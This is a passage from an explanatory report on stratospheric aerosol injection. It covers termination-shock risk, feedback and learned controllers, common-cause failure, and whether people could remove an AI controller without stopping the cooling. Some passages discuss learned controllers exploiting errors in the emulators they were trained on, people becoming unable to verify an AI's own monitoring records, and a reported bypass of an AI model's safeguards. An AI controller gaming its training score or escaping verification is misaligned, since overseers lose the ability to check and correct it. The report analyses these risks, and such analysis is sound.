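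Tang and Kemp cite estimates of between 0.46% and 20.3% for the chance of a large solar storm in about a decade. For accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia, they cite a model that gives 0.9% a year. If those rates stayed constant over a 50-year programme, the chance of at least one such storm would be between 2% and 68%, and the chance of such a war would be 36%. The first range is too wide to be very useful, and the second figure comes from a single model. Both also cover only the triggering event, and a termination shock would still require that nobody restarted the flights.

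The arithmetic does show why a programme's length matters. Tang and Kemp point out that every extra decade gives another catastrophe more time to occur. A gradual phase-out is the safest way to end a programme, but it takes decades and so prolongs the risk of an unplanned end.

### Where the disagreement lies

The two sides agree about the extremes. Tang and Kemp think SAI would be fairly easy to protect against natural disasters and terrorist attacks. Parker and Irvine accept that an asteroid strike, a global nuclear war or a catastrophic pandemic could end a programme, and that few policies could prevent this.

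Parker and Irvine answer the double catastrophe argument by saying that SRM is not unique, since people already depend on modern farming and healthcare, whose collapse would also make any global disaster worse. That is true, but nobody can choose to do without farming, whereas the world does not yet depend on SAI and could still decide to mask only a little warming. Baum and his co-authors offer a better test, which is to compare the chance of permanently losing advanced civilisation with and without SAI, counting the damage that unchecked climate change might do. They admit that a society spared decades of warming might be stronger when the other catastrophe arrived.

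Some of the disagreement is about things nobody yet knows. According to Scientific American's *When Global Catastrophes Collide*, the case for climate engineering depends on how likely another catastrophe is, whether the programme could survive it, and whether people could endure the warming if it did not. Much also depends on how much warming the programme would mask. Tang and Kemp expect governments to turn to SAI in an emergency, when the world is already very hot and politically divided, and they accuse their opponents of assuming the best case. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists termination shock among three global catastrophic risks of geoengineering, but only if countries have not cut emissions significantly in the meantime.

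The rest is a judgement about how governments behave. Parker and Irvine say that states need only avoid "wanton irrationality" to keep backups, though they mention the flooding of New Orleans and the Fukushima nuclear accident as cases where precautions fell short. Tang and Kemp reply that production of COVID-19 vaccines remained too low even though three billion extra doses would have brought benefits of $17.4 trillion, about 145 times their maximum cost of $120 billion.

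The vaccine comparison is weaker than it looks. Much of the benefit of extra doses would have gone to people in other countries, so governments had to act partly for their sake. But a single state with enough aircraft could restart SAI to protect itself, and this would cool other countries too. Tang and Kemp's argument is stronger for the years before a crisis, when someone has to pay for spare aircraft that may never fly. Each government can hope that another will buy them, and pressure to cut costs tends to eliminate such reserves. SRM360 takes a middle position, that the risk may be manageable but programmes that states run without cooperating could be much less stable.

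### A fault that every operator shares

Backups are valuable because their chances of failure multiply when the failures are independent. Suppose four states could each restart an interrupted programme, and each has a 10% chance of failing to do so in time. If their failures are independent, all four will fail in one interruption out of 10,000. If there is also a 1% chance that a single cause disables all four, the chance of total failure rises to about one in 100. Adding a fifth state that is vulnerable to the same cause hardly changes it.

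Engineers call the loss of several backups to a single cause a common-cause failure. The cause could be a war, a pandemic, a solar storm or a fault in shared software. If four states owned separate fleets but used the same AI controller, the fleets would be much less independent as backups than their separate ownership suggests.

A software failure in July 2024 shows how quickly this can happen. The American firm CrowdStrike makes a program that protects Windows computers from attack. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released new versions of the program in stages, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out small content files specifying which threats the program should look for, but without the same staged release. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, it sent out a faulty content file. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but by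 then computers around the world were crashing.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that CrowdStrike's update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services. *Cyber Resiliency* (2024), by the US government's audit office, GAO, reports that the outage grounded commercial flights and interrupted hospital care, and calls it potentially one of the largest IT outages in history. Withdrawing the update did not fix the computers that had already crashed. About 99% of the usual number of computers were back online by the evening of 29 July, ten days after the update.

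CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a small mistake. The new type of content file had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. In testing and in four earlier files of this type, the 21st field always held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value. The file of 19 July was the first to put a specific condition in that field. The company's automatic checker was written on the assumption that 21 values would be available, so it passed the file. The program then tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

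No AI was at fault. CrowdStrike describes the content files as separate from its product's machine learning. But an AI controller could fail in a similar way. Its developers would train and test it mostly in simulation, and the programme's first very large volcanic eruption might create conditions that none of their tests had covered. Tang and Kemp briefly consider a programme run by reinforcement learning and warn that it might generalise badly from incomplete data and that people might be unable to see how it reached its decisions. If every operator used the same controller, they would all get the same bad instructions at once.

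Still, an outage like CrowdStrike's would do almost no harm to the climate. If it grounded every SAI aircraft for ten days, less than 3% of the particles would fall out. Even the shortest deadline in the earlier example, for a failure in one hemisphere, was more than five weeks. To cause a termination shock, a software fault would have to last for months, or happen during another disaster that kept people from fixing it.

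An attacker could try to prolong a stop. Tang and Kemp expect SAI to be a target and cite the May 2021 ransomware attack that shut down an American fuel pipeline until the attackers received about $5 million. They also mention a 2000 attack in Maroochy by a disgruntled former employee. A large SAI programme would have many employees too, and it would be controversial. A shared controller would also weaken Parker and Irvine's argument that no single actor could stop SRM, because whoever controlled its software could interrupt every fleet that relied on it. In a footnote, Baum and his colleagues mention that a group with moral objections to SAI could gain control of the system. They think this is much less likely than a catastrophe, but they were not considering a programme with one controller.

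A controller that keeps working but gives bad instructions may be harder to handle than one that crashes. After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing content files to a small group of computers and checking for problems before releasing them more widely. This works well when a fault shows within minutes. An error in steering the climate could take years to distinguish from natural variation, so operators who tested a new controller on part of the fleet might see nothing wrong and install it everywhere. If they discovered the error later, they might have to switch off the same software in every country at once.

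### What automation could keep running

AI control could also prevent or shorten some interruptions. Software that compared daily particle measurements with the flight plan could detect a blocked nozzle or a missing squadron long before the temperature changed. Early detection would be most useful when the flights in only one hemisphere had failed, because operators would then have the least time for repairs.

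A large volcanic eruption would also call for a quick response. Tang and Kemp cite research suggesting that a large programme should cut its injections within weeks and may need to increase them in the hemisphere opposite the eruption. They doubt that governments would agree on this in time, especially if the eruption had also disrupted trade. A controller with authority to act could make the change while governments were still negotiating, but it could also make a serious mistake before anyone objected.

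In a pandemic, an AI controller could keep planning flights while the programme's scientists were ill or working on something more urgent. This addresses one of Tang and Kemp's worries, that governments in a crisis would neglect the programme. But people would still have to make the particles and refuel and repair the aircraft. Unless machines could do that work too, the flights would stop if those workers were absent.

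Automation would help much less in a solar storm. Uncrewed aircraft would avoid the radiation limits on crews' flying time, but Tang and Kemp expect electrical damage to disable many of them. Energetic particles can also flip bits in a computer's memory and produce false commands. A programme that people could run with printed schedules and simple instruments might recover sooner than one that needed a data centre and constant satellite measurements.

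Continuing the flights would sometimes be the wrong response. After a nuclear war, for example, smoke would already be cooling the planet, and further injections would make the cold worse. The controller would need to recognise a situation that had never occurred before, using whatever instruments had survived, then pause the injections and resume them as the smoke cleared.

If a software fault or cyberattack stops the controller from sending instructions, Parker and Irvine's safeguards still work as long as crews can keep flying to an old schedule. If no aircraft can leave without fresh instructions, and the backup fleets use the same controller, a single fault can ground every fleet.

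## How do algorithms decide how much to inject, and what does machine learning add?

Climate modellers already use automatic controllers to run simulated injection programmes. Most are short formulas that use no machine learning. Once a year, the formula compares the simulated temperature with a target and calculates how much to inject the following year. A few researchers have tried learned controllers instead. If learned controllers do little better than the formulas, operators could give up an AI controller without losing much.

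### The feedback formula

The standard method is proportional-integral feedback, which engineers also use to hold a car at a set speed:

u(t) = Kp · e(t) + Ki · ∫ e dt

Here u is the injection rate and e is the error, meaning the measured temperature minus the target. The first term multiplies the present error by a constant, Kp. With this term alone, the temperature would settle above the target, because the injections would shrink along with the error. The second term multiplies the sum of all past errors by another constant, Ki. This term grows while the planet is too warm and stays constant once the error reaches zero, so the injections continue.

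*Idealized modeling of stratospheric aerosol injection deployment scenarios with two non-cooperative actors* (Määttänen, Ravetta and colleagues, 2026) sets Kp at 0.8 and Ki at 0.6, with injections measured in millions of tons of sulphur a year. Suppose the world has been 0.5°C too warm for a year. The Kp term gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and the Ki term gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.3, so the operators should inject 0.7 million tons of sulphur a year. That is equivalent to 1.4 million tons of sulphur dioxide, about 7% of what Mount Pinatubo released. The table continues the example with invented temperatures.

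| Year | Error (°C) | First term | Second term | Injection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 5 | −0.1 | −0.08 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

In year 4 the temperature is on target, but the formula still sets the injection at 0.66 million tons because of the running total. In year 5 the world is slightly too cool, so the formula reduces the amount.

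Choosing a smaller Kp makes the controller respond less to natural temperature variation but delays its arrival at the target. Global temperature varies naturally by about 0.11°C from year to year, and one warm year of that size would add 0.15 million tons to the injections. When Määttänen and colleagues changed the controller's constants by factors of two and ten, their results did not change much.

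### Three temperatures and four latitudes

A programme could hold the global average steady and still leave the poles too warm or shift the tropical rains. In 2017, Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues, in *First Simulations of Designing Stratospheric Sulfate Aerosol Geoengineering*, controlled three quantities at once:

T₀ = average of T over the Earth's surface

T₁ = average of T · sin(latitude)

T₂ = average of T · ½(3 sin²(latitude) − 1)

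T₀ is the global mean temperature. The sine is positive in the northern hemisphere and negative in the southern, so T₁ rises when the north warms more than the south. The weight in T₂ is negative in the tropics and positive beyond about 35° of latitude, so T₂ rises when the poles warm faster than the equator.

In the simulations, sulphur dioxide enters the stratosphere at 30° south, 15° south, 15° north and 30° north. Injecting at 15° in both hemispheres mainly cools the planet as a whole. Shifting injections from one hemisphere to the other changes T₁, and injecting more at 30° in both hemispheres cools the high latitudes and changes T₂. Some combinations of targets can't be met because they would require injecting a negative amount.

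Kravitz and colleagues also gave the controller a feedforward term, an advance estimate of how much the injections would have to grow. Without intervention, their model warmed by about 0.06°C a year. It cooled by about 5.3°C for each unit of aerosol optical depth, a measure of how much light the particles block, so the optical depth would have to rise by about 0.011 a year to offset the warming. The feedback then had to correct only the errors in this estimate.

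The feedback compensated for some errors in the estimate. Over 80 years of very high emissions (RCP8.5), the typical departures from target were 0.19°C for T₀, 0.06°C for T₁ and 0.04°C for T₂. By the final year, the controller was setting injections at 51 million tons of sulphur dioxide a year, equivalent to two and a half Pinatubo eruptions. Because the targets were annual averages, summers became too cool and winters stayed too warm. Global rainfall also fell below its 2020 level.

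This controller became the basis for the Geoengineering Large Ensemble (GLENS), a set of 20 simulations that many later studies draw on. GLENS assumed very high emissions and injections starting in 2020. *Assessing Responses and Impacts of Solar climate intervention on the Earth system* (Richter, Visioni and colleagues, 2022) introduced a more plausible successor, ARISE-SAI, which assumes moderate emissions, begins injections in 2035 and holds warming at about 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. After each simulated year, the controller, whose code is publicly available, calculates the three temperatures and sets the four injection rates for the next year.

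The two sets of simulations used similar controllers in successive versions of one climate model but injected at different latitudes. GLENS injected most of its sulphur dioxide at 30° north and ARISE-SAI at 15° south, according to Lee and colleagues. Fasullo and Richter (2022), in *Scenario and Model Dependence of Strategic Solar Climate Intervention in CESM*, found large differences in where the particles ended up. Brody, MacMartin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing stratospheric aerosol injection strategy optimization in CESM and UKESM*, searched for the best strategy in an American and a British model. The best strategy injected at lower latitudes in the American model and at high latitudes in the British one, mainly because greenhouse gases produce different patterns of warming in the two models. Brody and colleagues conclude that nobody can be sure in advance which strategy the real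 world would need, though the uncertainty would shrink once a programme was under way.

These disagreements make a good case for feedback. *Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications* (Cavraro, 2024) points out that a plan computed from a model alone carries all of the model's errors, many of which operators can correct if they keep updating the plan with measurements. The formula found a workable set of injections in both GLENS and ARISE-SAI, although nobody had known beforehand that they would differ so much. But it corrects only errors that are measured, so two programmes can meet the same three temperature targets and leave the Atlantic circulation in different states, as described earlier.

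### Two operators who do not talk to each other

Määttänen and colleagues simulated two independent operators who each follow the formula. Their climate model is very simple, with a surface layer and a deep-ocean layer for each hemisphere and an equation for the Indian monsoon. Greenhouse gas forcing climbs to 4 watts per square metre over a century, stays there for 50 years and then declines slightly. Neither operator has information about the other's injections.

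| What the operators do | Result |
|---|---|
| One operator cools the northern hemisphere from 15° north | Reaches its target in about 20 years; monsoon rain falls by 7% |
| Each cools its own hemisphere, from 15° north and 15° south | Both reach their targets in about 10 years; monsoon unchanged |
| Both cool the globe from the equator | Target reached; monsoon rain falls by 2.2% |
| One cools the north; 30 years later the other injects at 15° south to restore the monsoon | Both succeed, and the south ends up as cool as the north |
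| Both cool the globe, but one stops for 20 years | Temperature rises 0.5°C above target |
| Both cool the globe, but take turns stopping for 10 years | Temperature is about 1°C above target |
| Each cools its own hemisphere, but stops for 5 years whenever it overshoots by 0.1°C | Temperature swings by nearly 1°C and averages 0.5°C above target |

The results were mostly good as long as both operators kept injecting. Each controller responded to the temperature, which already reflected the other's injections, so the two coordinated without communicating. When one operator stopped for 20 years, the other increased its injections to the maximum and prevented most of the termination shock.

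When the first operator resumed, it needed to inject much less than before because the second was still working at nearly full capacity. Once the temperature is close to the target, both running totals stop changing, so nothing in either controller moves the burden back to an equal split, and the operators would have to negotiate one.

In the last experiment, people cause the trouble by overruling a controller that is working properly. They stop injecting when their hemisphere is 0.1°C too cool, which is less than the natural variation from year to year, so chance alone often triggers a stop. Määttänen and colleagues describe this rule as unrealistic and use it to imitate unstable politics. Still, the experiment suggests that a human override can make a programme worse if officials use it whenever they dislike the weather.

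The researchers also simulated a volcanic eruption during a programme with one operator. The controller had no feedforward, so it began to cut the injections only after the temperature had dropped, and then only slightly. The eruption's effect lasted about five years. An operator who saw the eruption could have cut the injections at once, using only a simple written rule.

### Learning by trial and error

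*Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (2019), a survey of possible uses of AI, quotes an earlier description of climate engineering as "one of the most critical engineering design and control challenges ever considered". The survey suggests that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to raise its score, could help decide where and when to release aerosols.

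Schroeder and Hornigold worked out a design for this in the same year. Once a simulated year, the program would choose one of ten injection levels for each of 73 latitude bands, which makes 10⁷³ possible combinations. Each training run would last ten years. The score for a year would be

r = −max [αP · |ΔP| + αT · |ΔT|]

where ΔP and ΔT are the changes in rainfall and temperature from pre-industrial conditions, αP and αT set their relative importance, and the maximum is over every place on the map. The program would therefore try to protect whichever place was worst off.

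Simulating one year in their chosen climate model took about 15 hours, far too slow for this kind of training. They planned to train a neural network on 2,000 samples from the model to predict the next year in milliseconds, and then to check the finished controller in the full model. Their paper is a proposal and reports no results from a trained controller. The ten-year runs are also a weakness, because training would not penalize slow damage to the oceans that appears after the tenth year.

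Quan, Koll and colleagues, in *Solar Geoengineering Strategies Based on Reinforcement Learning*, carried out the first real test in December 2025. They used an older three-dimensional climate model with a simplified ocean that has no currents. In the main task, carbon dioxide doubled overnight, and a neural network had to keep the climate as it was. Every simulated month, it set the amount of aerosol at seven latitudes. Its score was

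r = −√(a² + b²)

where a is the average departure from the target temperature, as a fraction of the departure that doubled carbon dioxide would cause without any intervention. The term b is the same for rainfall minus evaporation. The researchers added up the monthly scores over 30 years, then reset the model and ran it again.

The network began with random choices and scored about −400. It reached its best score, −99, after 34 runs. The researchers also tried a range of aerosol patterns that never changed, and the best scored −124. By this measure, the network's best run deviated a fifth less than the best fixed pattern.

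Quan and colleagues did not compare the network with the feedback formula, and they say that future work should. Their results limit how far the network could have outscored the formula in this task. The network already scored slightly better than an undisturbed climate, which also drifts from its average, so there was little room left to improve. A formula that scored between −124 and −99 would have been at most 25 points behind, and the formula has the advantage that people can read it.

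The network did learn a useful strategy in another task, where injections began only after warming had passed 2.5°C. It started with about 50% more aerosol than it would eventually need and reduced the amount within ten years. This makes physical sense because the extra cooling at the start overcomes the heat stored in the ocean. But Quan and colleagues consider the strategy dangerous, since operators would have to scale up very fast with little time to test for side effects. Training did not discourage this because the network's score included no penalty for scaling up quickly.

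### Working backwards through a climate model

A reinforcement learning algorithm learns only from the climate model's outputs, without access to the calculations that produce them. Some newer climate models are differentiable, which means a program can work backwards through the calculations to find how a small change in each control would alter the result. *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models* (Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay, 2026) uses this method to design an intervention.

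The researchers warmed the ocean surface by 4°C everywhere in a fairly simple atmospheric model. The program could then cool the ocean in five bands, centred on the equator and on 20° and 45° in each hemisphere, and had to bring air temperatures over land back to normal. It chose a cooling strength for each band, held these strengths for eight days, and chose again. The steps had to be short because weather is chaotic, and the backward calculation was reliable for only up to 14 days and failed by about 28. In two-year runs of 91 steps, the program removed 92.3% of the warming over land.

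Dubey and colleagues compared this with several simpler plans, using the factor by which each plan reduced the squared error over land:

- Equal cooling in all five bands, with the same total effort, reduced the temperature error 20.8-fold and the rainfall error 6.9-fold. The learned plan reduced them 27.4-fold and 9.8-fold.
- Fixed strengths calculated on the assumption that the climate responds linearly did worse than the learned plan on every variable. They also used less cooling, so the comparison is not quite fair, and the plan involved no feedback.
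- The learned plan's own average strengths, held constant for the whole run, did as well as the full plan to within the noise.

The last result matters most for dependence. Once the optimisation had found a better pattern of cooling, five fixed numbers worked as well as 91 updates, so an operator could write those numbers down and switch the optimiser off. Dubey and colleagues caution that their scores use annual averages, which cannot show much benefit from seasonal adjustments. The study also simulates cooling the ocean directly and leaves out the particles, clouds and aircraft.

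Finer control did not always help. Using seven bands instead of five made the reduction in temperature error 2.7 times as large. But when the researchers split the five bands into 30 separate patches of ocean, the program did worse on every variable, perhaps because it settled on a poor solution among so many possibilities.

### Errors in the emulator

Training a controller takes a lot of simulation. Quan and colleagues estimate that repeating their experiment in a state-of-the-art climate model would need about 3,000 simulated years, or two months on 2,000 processors. A government could afford that, but most researchers would prefer an emulator. *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?* (2026) distinguishes simple climate models, which use simplified physics, from machine learning emulators, which learn statistical relationships from data.

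CIDER, the emulator by Farley and colleagues, is closer to the first kind and runs on a laptop. For each of seven injection latitudes, it calculates how much light the particles will block, converts this into a change in global temperature, and multiplies that change by a fixed map for the latitude. It then adds up the resulting maps. In a test on a scenario outside its training data, the typical error in global temperature was 0.075°C, less than the natural variation from one year to the next. It also reproduced the main results of a simulation in which three uncoordinated operators started and stopped at different times.

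CIDER was trained on injections that produced about 1°C of cooling, and its errors grew as the scenarios moved away from that. It predicted 13% too little cooling for a milder programme and 8% too much for a stronger one. It also made a large error over the North Atlantic because it does not represent changes in the ocean circulation there. When Farley and colleagues fitted it to a British climate model, the temperatures looked right, but probably only because CIDER overestimated the amount of particles and underestimated the climate's response to them, so the two errors cancelled out.

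Neural emulators could capture more detail, but they have had few examples of SRM to learn from. *Spatiotemporal Pyramid Flow Matching for Climate Emulation* (2025) introduced ClimateSuite, the first machine learning dataset to include SAI, which contains 33,739 simulated years from ten climate models. It needed an extra input for stratospheric particles because the four standard inputs did not capture their effect. Most of the SAI data covers 2035 to 2070, a shorter period than many proposed programmes would last. *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators* (2026) lists cloud adjustments, a connected ocean and aerosol emissions among the features such emulators still need.

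These errors are a bigger problem for a learned controller than for a scientist who uses an emulator to explore scenarios. Training rewards whatever scores well in the emulator, including actions that score well only because the emulator is wrong. A controller trained in CIDER could not learn to protect the Atlantic circulation, because nothing it did would change the circulation in the emulator. Checking the finished controller in other models, as Schroeder and Hornigold plan to do, would catch some of these faults, but not those that all the models share. In *AI for Safe Climate Cooling*, Roesch, Bommer and colleagues (2026) propose tools to help experts detect physical relationships that a network has learned incorrectly, but this work is so far only a plan.

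### Whose climate counts in the score

The two scores above can favour different regions. Suppose one plan leaves each of ten equally large regions 0.3°C from its target, while a second leaves nine of them 0.1°C away and the tenth 1°C away. The average error is 0.3°C under the first plan and 0.19°C under the second, so a program that minimises the average, as Quan's did, would choose the second. Schroeder and Hornigold's program, which scores plans by their worst regional error, would choose the first. Neither choice is a technical mistake, but people in the tenth region would object strongly to the second plan.

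Quan's score also averages around each circle of latitude before it measures the error. Extra rain in India could therefore cancel out a drought at the same latitude in the Sahel, and the program would record no harm. The average counts every square kilometre equally, whether or not anyone lives there. Schroeder and Hornigold suggest that later versions could weight places by population or by their ability to cope. The two designs also have different target climates, one pre-industrial and the other close to today's.

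Small changes to the score an algorithm optimizes can have large effects. When Dubey and colleagues set their program to restore only the average temperature over land, it put 34% of its cooling on the equator and dried out the tropical rain belt. When they added the pattern of temperatures to the score, the rainfall error at the equator fell almost tenfold, even though the score did not include rainfall. Both versions removed a similar share of the average warming, so that figure alone would not have revealed the drying.

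The feedback formula involves disputed choices too, and Kravitz and colleagues say they are not qualified to decide which climate objectives matter most. But its choices are easier to see and change than a trained network's. The targets in ARISE-SAI are 288.64, 0.88 and −5.89 kelvin. If governments agreed on a cooler world, an engineer could edit the first number in a minute. A network trained to one set of weights would usually need retraining, which in Quan's experiment took about 1,000 simulated years.

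### Conditions that the training never covered

Quan's network was trained and tested on one scenario, a sudden doubling of carbon dioxide. Natural variation made each run a little different, but no run included a volcanic eruption, a partial failure of the fleet or a second operator. The researchers also warn that nothing guarantees that a learned controller will be stable.

Dubey and colleagues saw signs of this problem when they repeated their work in two other models. In one of these, LUCIE, a neural network trained on past weather, the strongest cooling was in the subtropics and the weakest at 45° north, whereas the other two models had their strongest cooling at 45° north. The researchers suspect that LUCIE behaves poorly because an ocean 4°C warmer lies outside its training data. The third model, NeuralGCM, combines physics with machine learning and became unstable after about a year.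 Still, the plan from the first model beat uniform cooling in all three, so a learned plan can work in models other than the one it was learned in.

The formula also has limits in new conditions, because its designers tune it to a model and assume that responses are roughly proportional. But it handles them better than a neural network does, because it reacts to the size of an error regardless of the cause, injecting more whenever the world is too warm. Engineers can also work out in advance how the formula will respond to any sequence of temperatures, as in the table above, whereas they can test a neural network only on the sequences they think of.

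### Does the job need AI?

A competent person with a spreadsheet could work out each year's injection rates for a programme like the one in ARISE-SAI in an afternoon, without AI. They would calculate three temperatures from weather records, subtract the target for each, update three running totals and use these to set four injection rates. Designing the controller is harder, and Quan and colleagues describe the process as complex and heavily manual. But experts need to do that only occasionally, and they can publish the result.

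More frequent updates would add little to this kind of steering. Quan's network acted every month, but its inputs were five-year averages, so each new month changed only a sixtieth of the data behind them. In GLENS, the pattern of injections stayed fairly constant throughout the simulation, according to Reflective's *Stratospheric Transport Feedback*. Eruptions and fleet failures require a faster response, but staff could prepare rules for those in advance.

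The case for AI is stronger when the goals go beyond a few averages. Quan and colleagues write that no linear algorithm has yet controlled more than three climate objectives at once. Lee, MacMartin and colleagues (2020) extended feedback control to rainfall and found trade-offs with temperature. A government that wanted to protect the Indian monsoon, Sahel rainfall and Arctic sea ice together would have to balance many interacting effects. A learned controller might do this better than a formula, but nobody has shown this yet. Quan's network controlled two variables, each averaged around every latitude, and some regional goals may be impossible for any controller because winds spread the particles so widely.

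Marine cloud brightening is harder to run by hand because operators would have to continually predict which clouds would soon form and respond to spray. If a thousand ships each needed one decision a day, there would be 365,000 decisions a year, too many for people to make individually. Ordinary forecasting software might handle many of them without a learned controller.

An aerosol programme also involves faster tasks than steering the climate. Cavraro separates a slow loop, which decides every few months or years what the intervention should achieve, from a fast loop, which gets the equipment to deliver it. Cavraro mentions reinforcement learning as an option for the fast loop. AI could schedule aircraft, maintenance and fuel for hundreds of flights while people kept control of the annual targets. Such a programme might still depend on AI, because people could not deliver the injections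 they had chosen if they were unable to organise the flights themselves.

The need for AI could also grow after a programme starts. Suppose operators begin with the formula and later switch to an AI controller that keeps one country's monsoon closer to normal. Farmers there respond by planting different crops, and the government builds fewer reservoirs. Going back to the formula would still hold the global temperature steady, but that country would lose the rainfall it had planned around, and its government would have good reason to oppose the change.

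## Can people remove the AI without stopping the cooling?

People can remove the AI and keep the cooling, as long as they have a replacement running in time. Aircraft carry the particles to the stratosphere, and an AI controller only works out how much they should carry and where. If engineers switched it off, the aircraft, the particle factories and the crews would still be there. The pilots could repeat last month's schedule while scientists worked out new injection rates with the feedback formula.

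### How long the replacement can take

Fallback operation means running the intervention without the AI controller, by hand or with a simpler algorithm. The handover time, H, is how long people need to establish it once the AI has gone. If the aircraft stop when the AI does, they must fly again within the buffer period, B, so removal is safe if

H < B

This condition is an original inference from the buffer period that Parker and Irvine describe. They do not state it themselves, and they do not discuss AI. The condition becomes easier to meet if the crews can repeat the last schedule. If that schedule stays good enough for a time S, removal is safe if

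H < S + B

S could be several years. In the earlier example, the particles mask 2 watts per square metre after 50 years of steady growth, so the programme has been adding 0.04 watts per square metre a year. If the operators froze the schedule, the planet in the two-layer model would be only about 0.03°C too warm after five years and 0.1°C too warm after ten. But a large volcanic eruption could make the old schedule harmful within weeks, so the crews would also need a written rule for cutting injections after an eruption.

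Engineers could also cut injections sharply by mistake when they switch to the formula. A newly installed copy would start its running total of past errors from zero, although that total determines most of the injection rate once the temperature is near its target. Suppose the AI had been injecting 5 million tons of sulphur a year and the world was 0.1°C too warm. With the constants from the earlier example (0.8 and 0.6), the new formula would set the rate at 0.14 million tons a year, a cut of 97%. The engineers can avoid this by starting the running total at 8.33, because 0.6 × 8.33 = 5. The first rate would then be 5.14 million tons a year. But they need an accurate record of the AI's injections to choose the right starting value.

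Repeating the last schedule doesn't help if people are removing the AI because of that schedule. The crews would have to go back to an older schedule that people still trusted. In the example, a schedule from five years earlier would deliver about 10% too little cooling, which is tolerable for a while.

### How much the AI has taken over

The handover time depends on how many functions the AI was performing. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. To achieve a goal, people need a working loop of three functions: sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, and intervening. In a climate programme, an AI could take over one of these functions or all of them.

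An AI that only sets the injection rates is the easiest to remove. It makes some of the decisions, and people can replace it with the old schedule and then the formula. They might protect regional rainfall less well, but the global temperature would hardly change.

If the AI also runs the logistics, it does much of the work of the intervention. *From Particles to Policy* (Yahav, Spector and colleagues, 2026) estimates that masking 2.5 watts per square metre would take 17 million tons of manufactured particles a year and about 2,000 aircraft. That is roughly 47,000 tons a day, or 23 tons per aircraft. If people removed the AI, its last timetable would soon stop working, because aircraft break down and storms close runways. Staff planning by hand would probably manage fewer flights.

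If the staff could manage 70% of the flights without the AI, the example programme would lose at most 30% of its cooling. The extra warming would take about five years to reach the 0.2°C allowance, compared with about one year after a complete stop. The fallback can therefore be worse than the AI, as long as it keeps most of the aircraft flying while people build a better system.

Removing the AI is hardest when it also runs the monitoring and the climate models that people use to judge it. Weather agencies would still publish temperatures, so the formula would have its inputs. But if only the AI had been measuring the particles in the stratosphere, the new operators would not know how much material was there or whether the AI's records were true. They could keep flying the last recorded schedule, but they could not be sure the aircraft had actually followed it.

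No such programme exists, so the handover times in this table are rough guesses.

| What the AI runs | What people need to replace it | Handover time for SAI | Handover time for MCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection or spraying rates | The old schedule and a formula, or a simple spraying rule | Days to weeks | Weeks |
| Rates and logistics | Planners, dispatchers and maintenance records as well | Weeks for most flights, months for all | Months |
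| Rates, logistics, monitoring and models | Instruments and models that the AI does not run as well | Months, or years if nobody else has been measuring | Months to years |

A stratospheric programme easily meets the condition in the first row and probably meets it in the second. Whether it meets the condition in the third row depends on whether other people have kept measuring.

Marine cloud brightening (MCB) leaves less time for a handover. Each day's spraying plan suits only that day's clouds, so S is close to zero. The buffer period is also shorter. If a global MCB programme were masking 1°C, the temperature would rise by 0.2°C within three to eleven months of a stop, depending on which ocean model from the earlier example is right. With 3°C masked, the same rise would take between ten days and a little over three months, so a handover that takes months could be too slow. Operators could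 instead spray whenever an ordinary weather forecast predicted low cloud. This would waste salt and fuel on clouds that did not respond, but it would keep some of the cooling.

### Nineteen days without two AI models

In June 2026 the US government took two leading AI models out of use with a few hours' notice. The models had nothing to do with the climate, but their withdrawal is a real example of an interruption with known dates.

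The American company Anthropic released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, it received an order barring all foreign nationals from using them, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The software developer Willison (2026) was running a script that greeted Fable 5 about once a minute. The replies stopped at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the order, and the error message directed users to an older model, Opus 4.8.

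The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities. A group of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. The suspension lasted 19 days by McCann's count in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026).

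If one of these models had been running an SAI programme whose aircraft could not fly without it, the programme would have lost about 5% of its particles in 19 days (1 − exp(−19/365) ≈ 0.05). With 1°C masked, the planet would have warmed by about a hundredth of a degree before the cooling recovered. An MCB programme would have lost nearly all its brightening for more than two weeks. The planet would still have warmed by only 0.01°C to 0.1°C, but a reef that needed shade during a marine heatwave could have suffered badly.

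So this interruption was short enough to be harmless for SAI, but the way it began is more worrying. The order came from outside, without warning, and an operator in the same position would have had one evening to start the fallback. According to Lawfare, nobody had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model before, so few users would have planned for it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes American policy as volatile.

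The order also targeted foreigners. If several countries had shared a controller from an American supplier, the others could have lost it while the United States kept it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that the US administration's later framework for AI models was still unpublished in October, so it was unclear whether companies may share models with other governments. A state that relied on such a controller would therefore have trouble judging how likely it was to lose access.

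An operator could keep a copy of the controller on its own computers so that the supplier could not switch it off remotely, although export controls might still cover the copy. If people were removing the AI because it had gone wrong, the copy would have the same faults, and they would need a different kind of fallback, such as the formula.

The episode is a weak test of dependence. The models had been available for only three days, so hardly anyone had had time to forget how to manage without them, and all of Anthropic's other models kept working. A controller that had run a programme for 20 years would be much harder to replace, even in 19 days.

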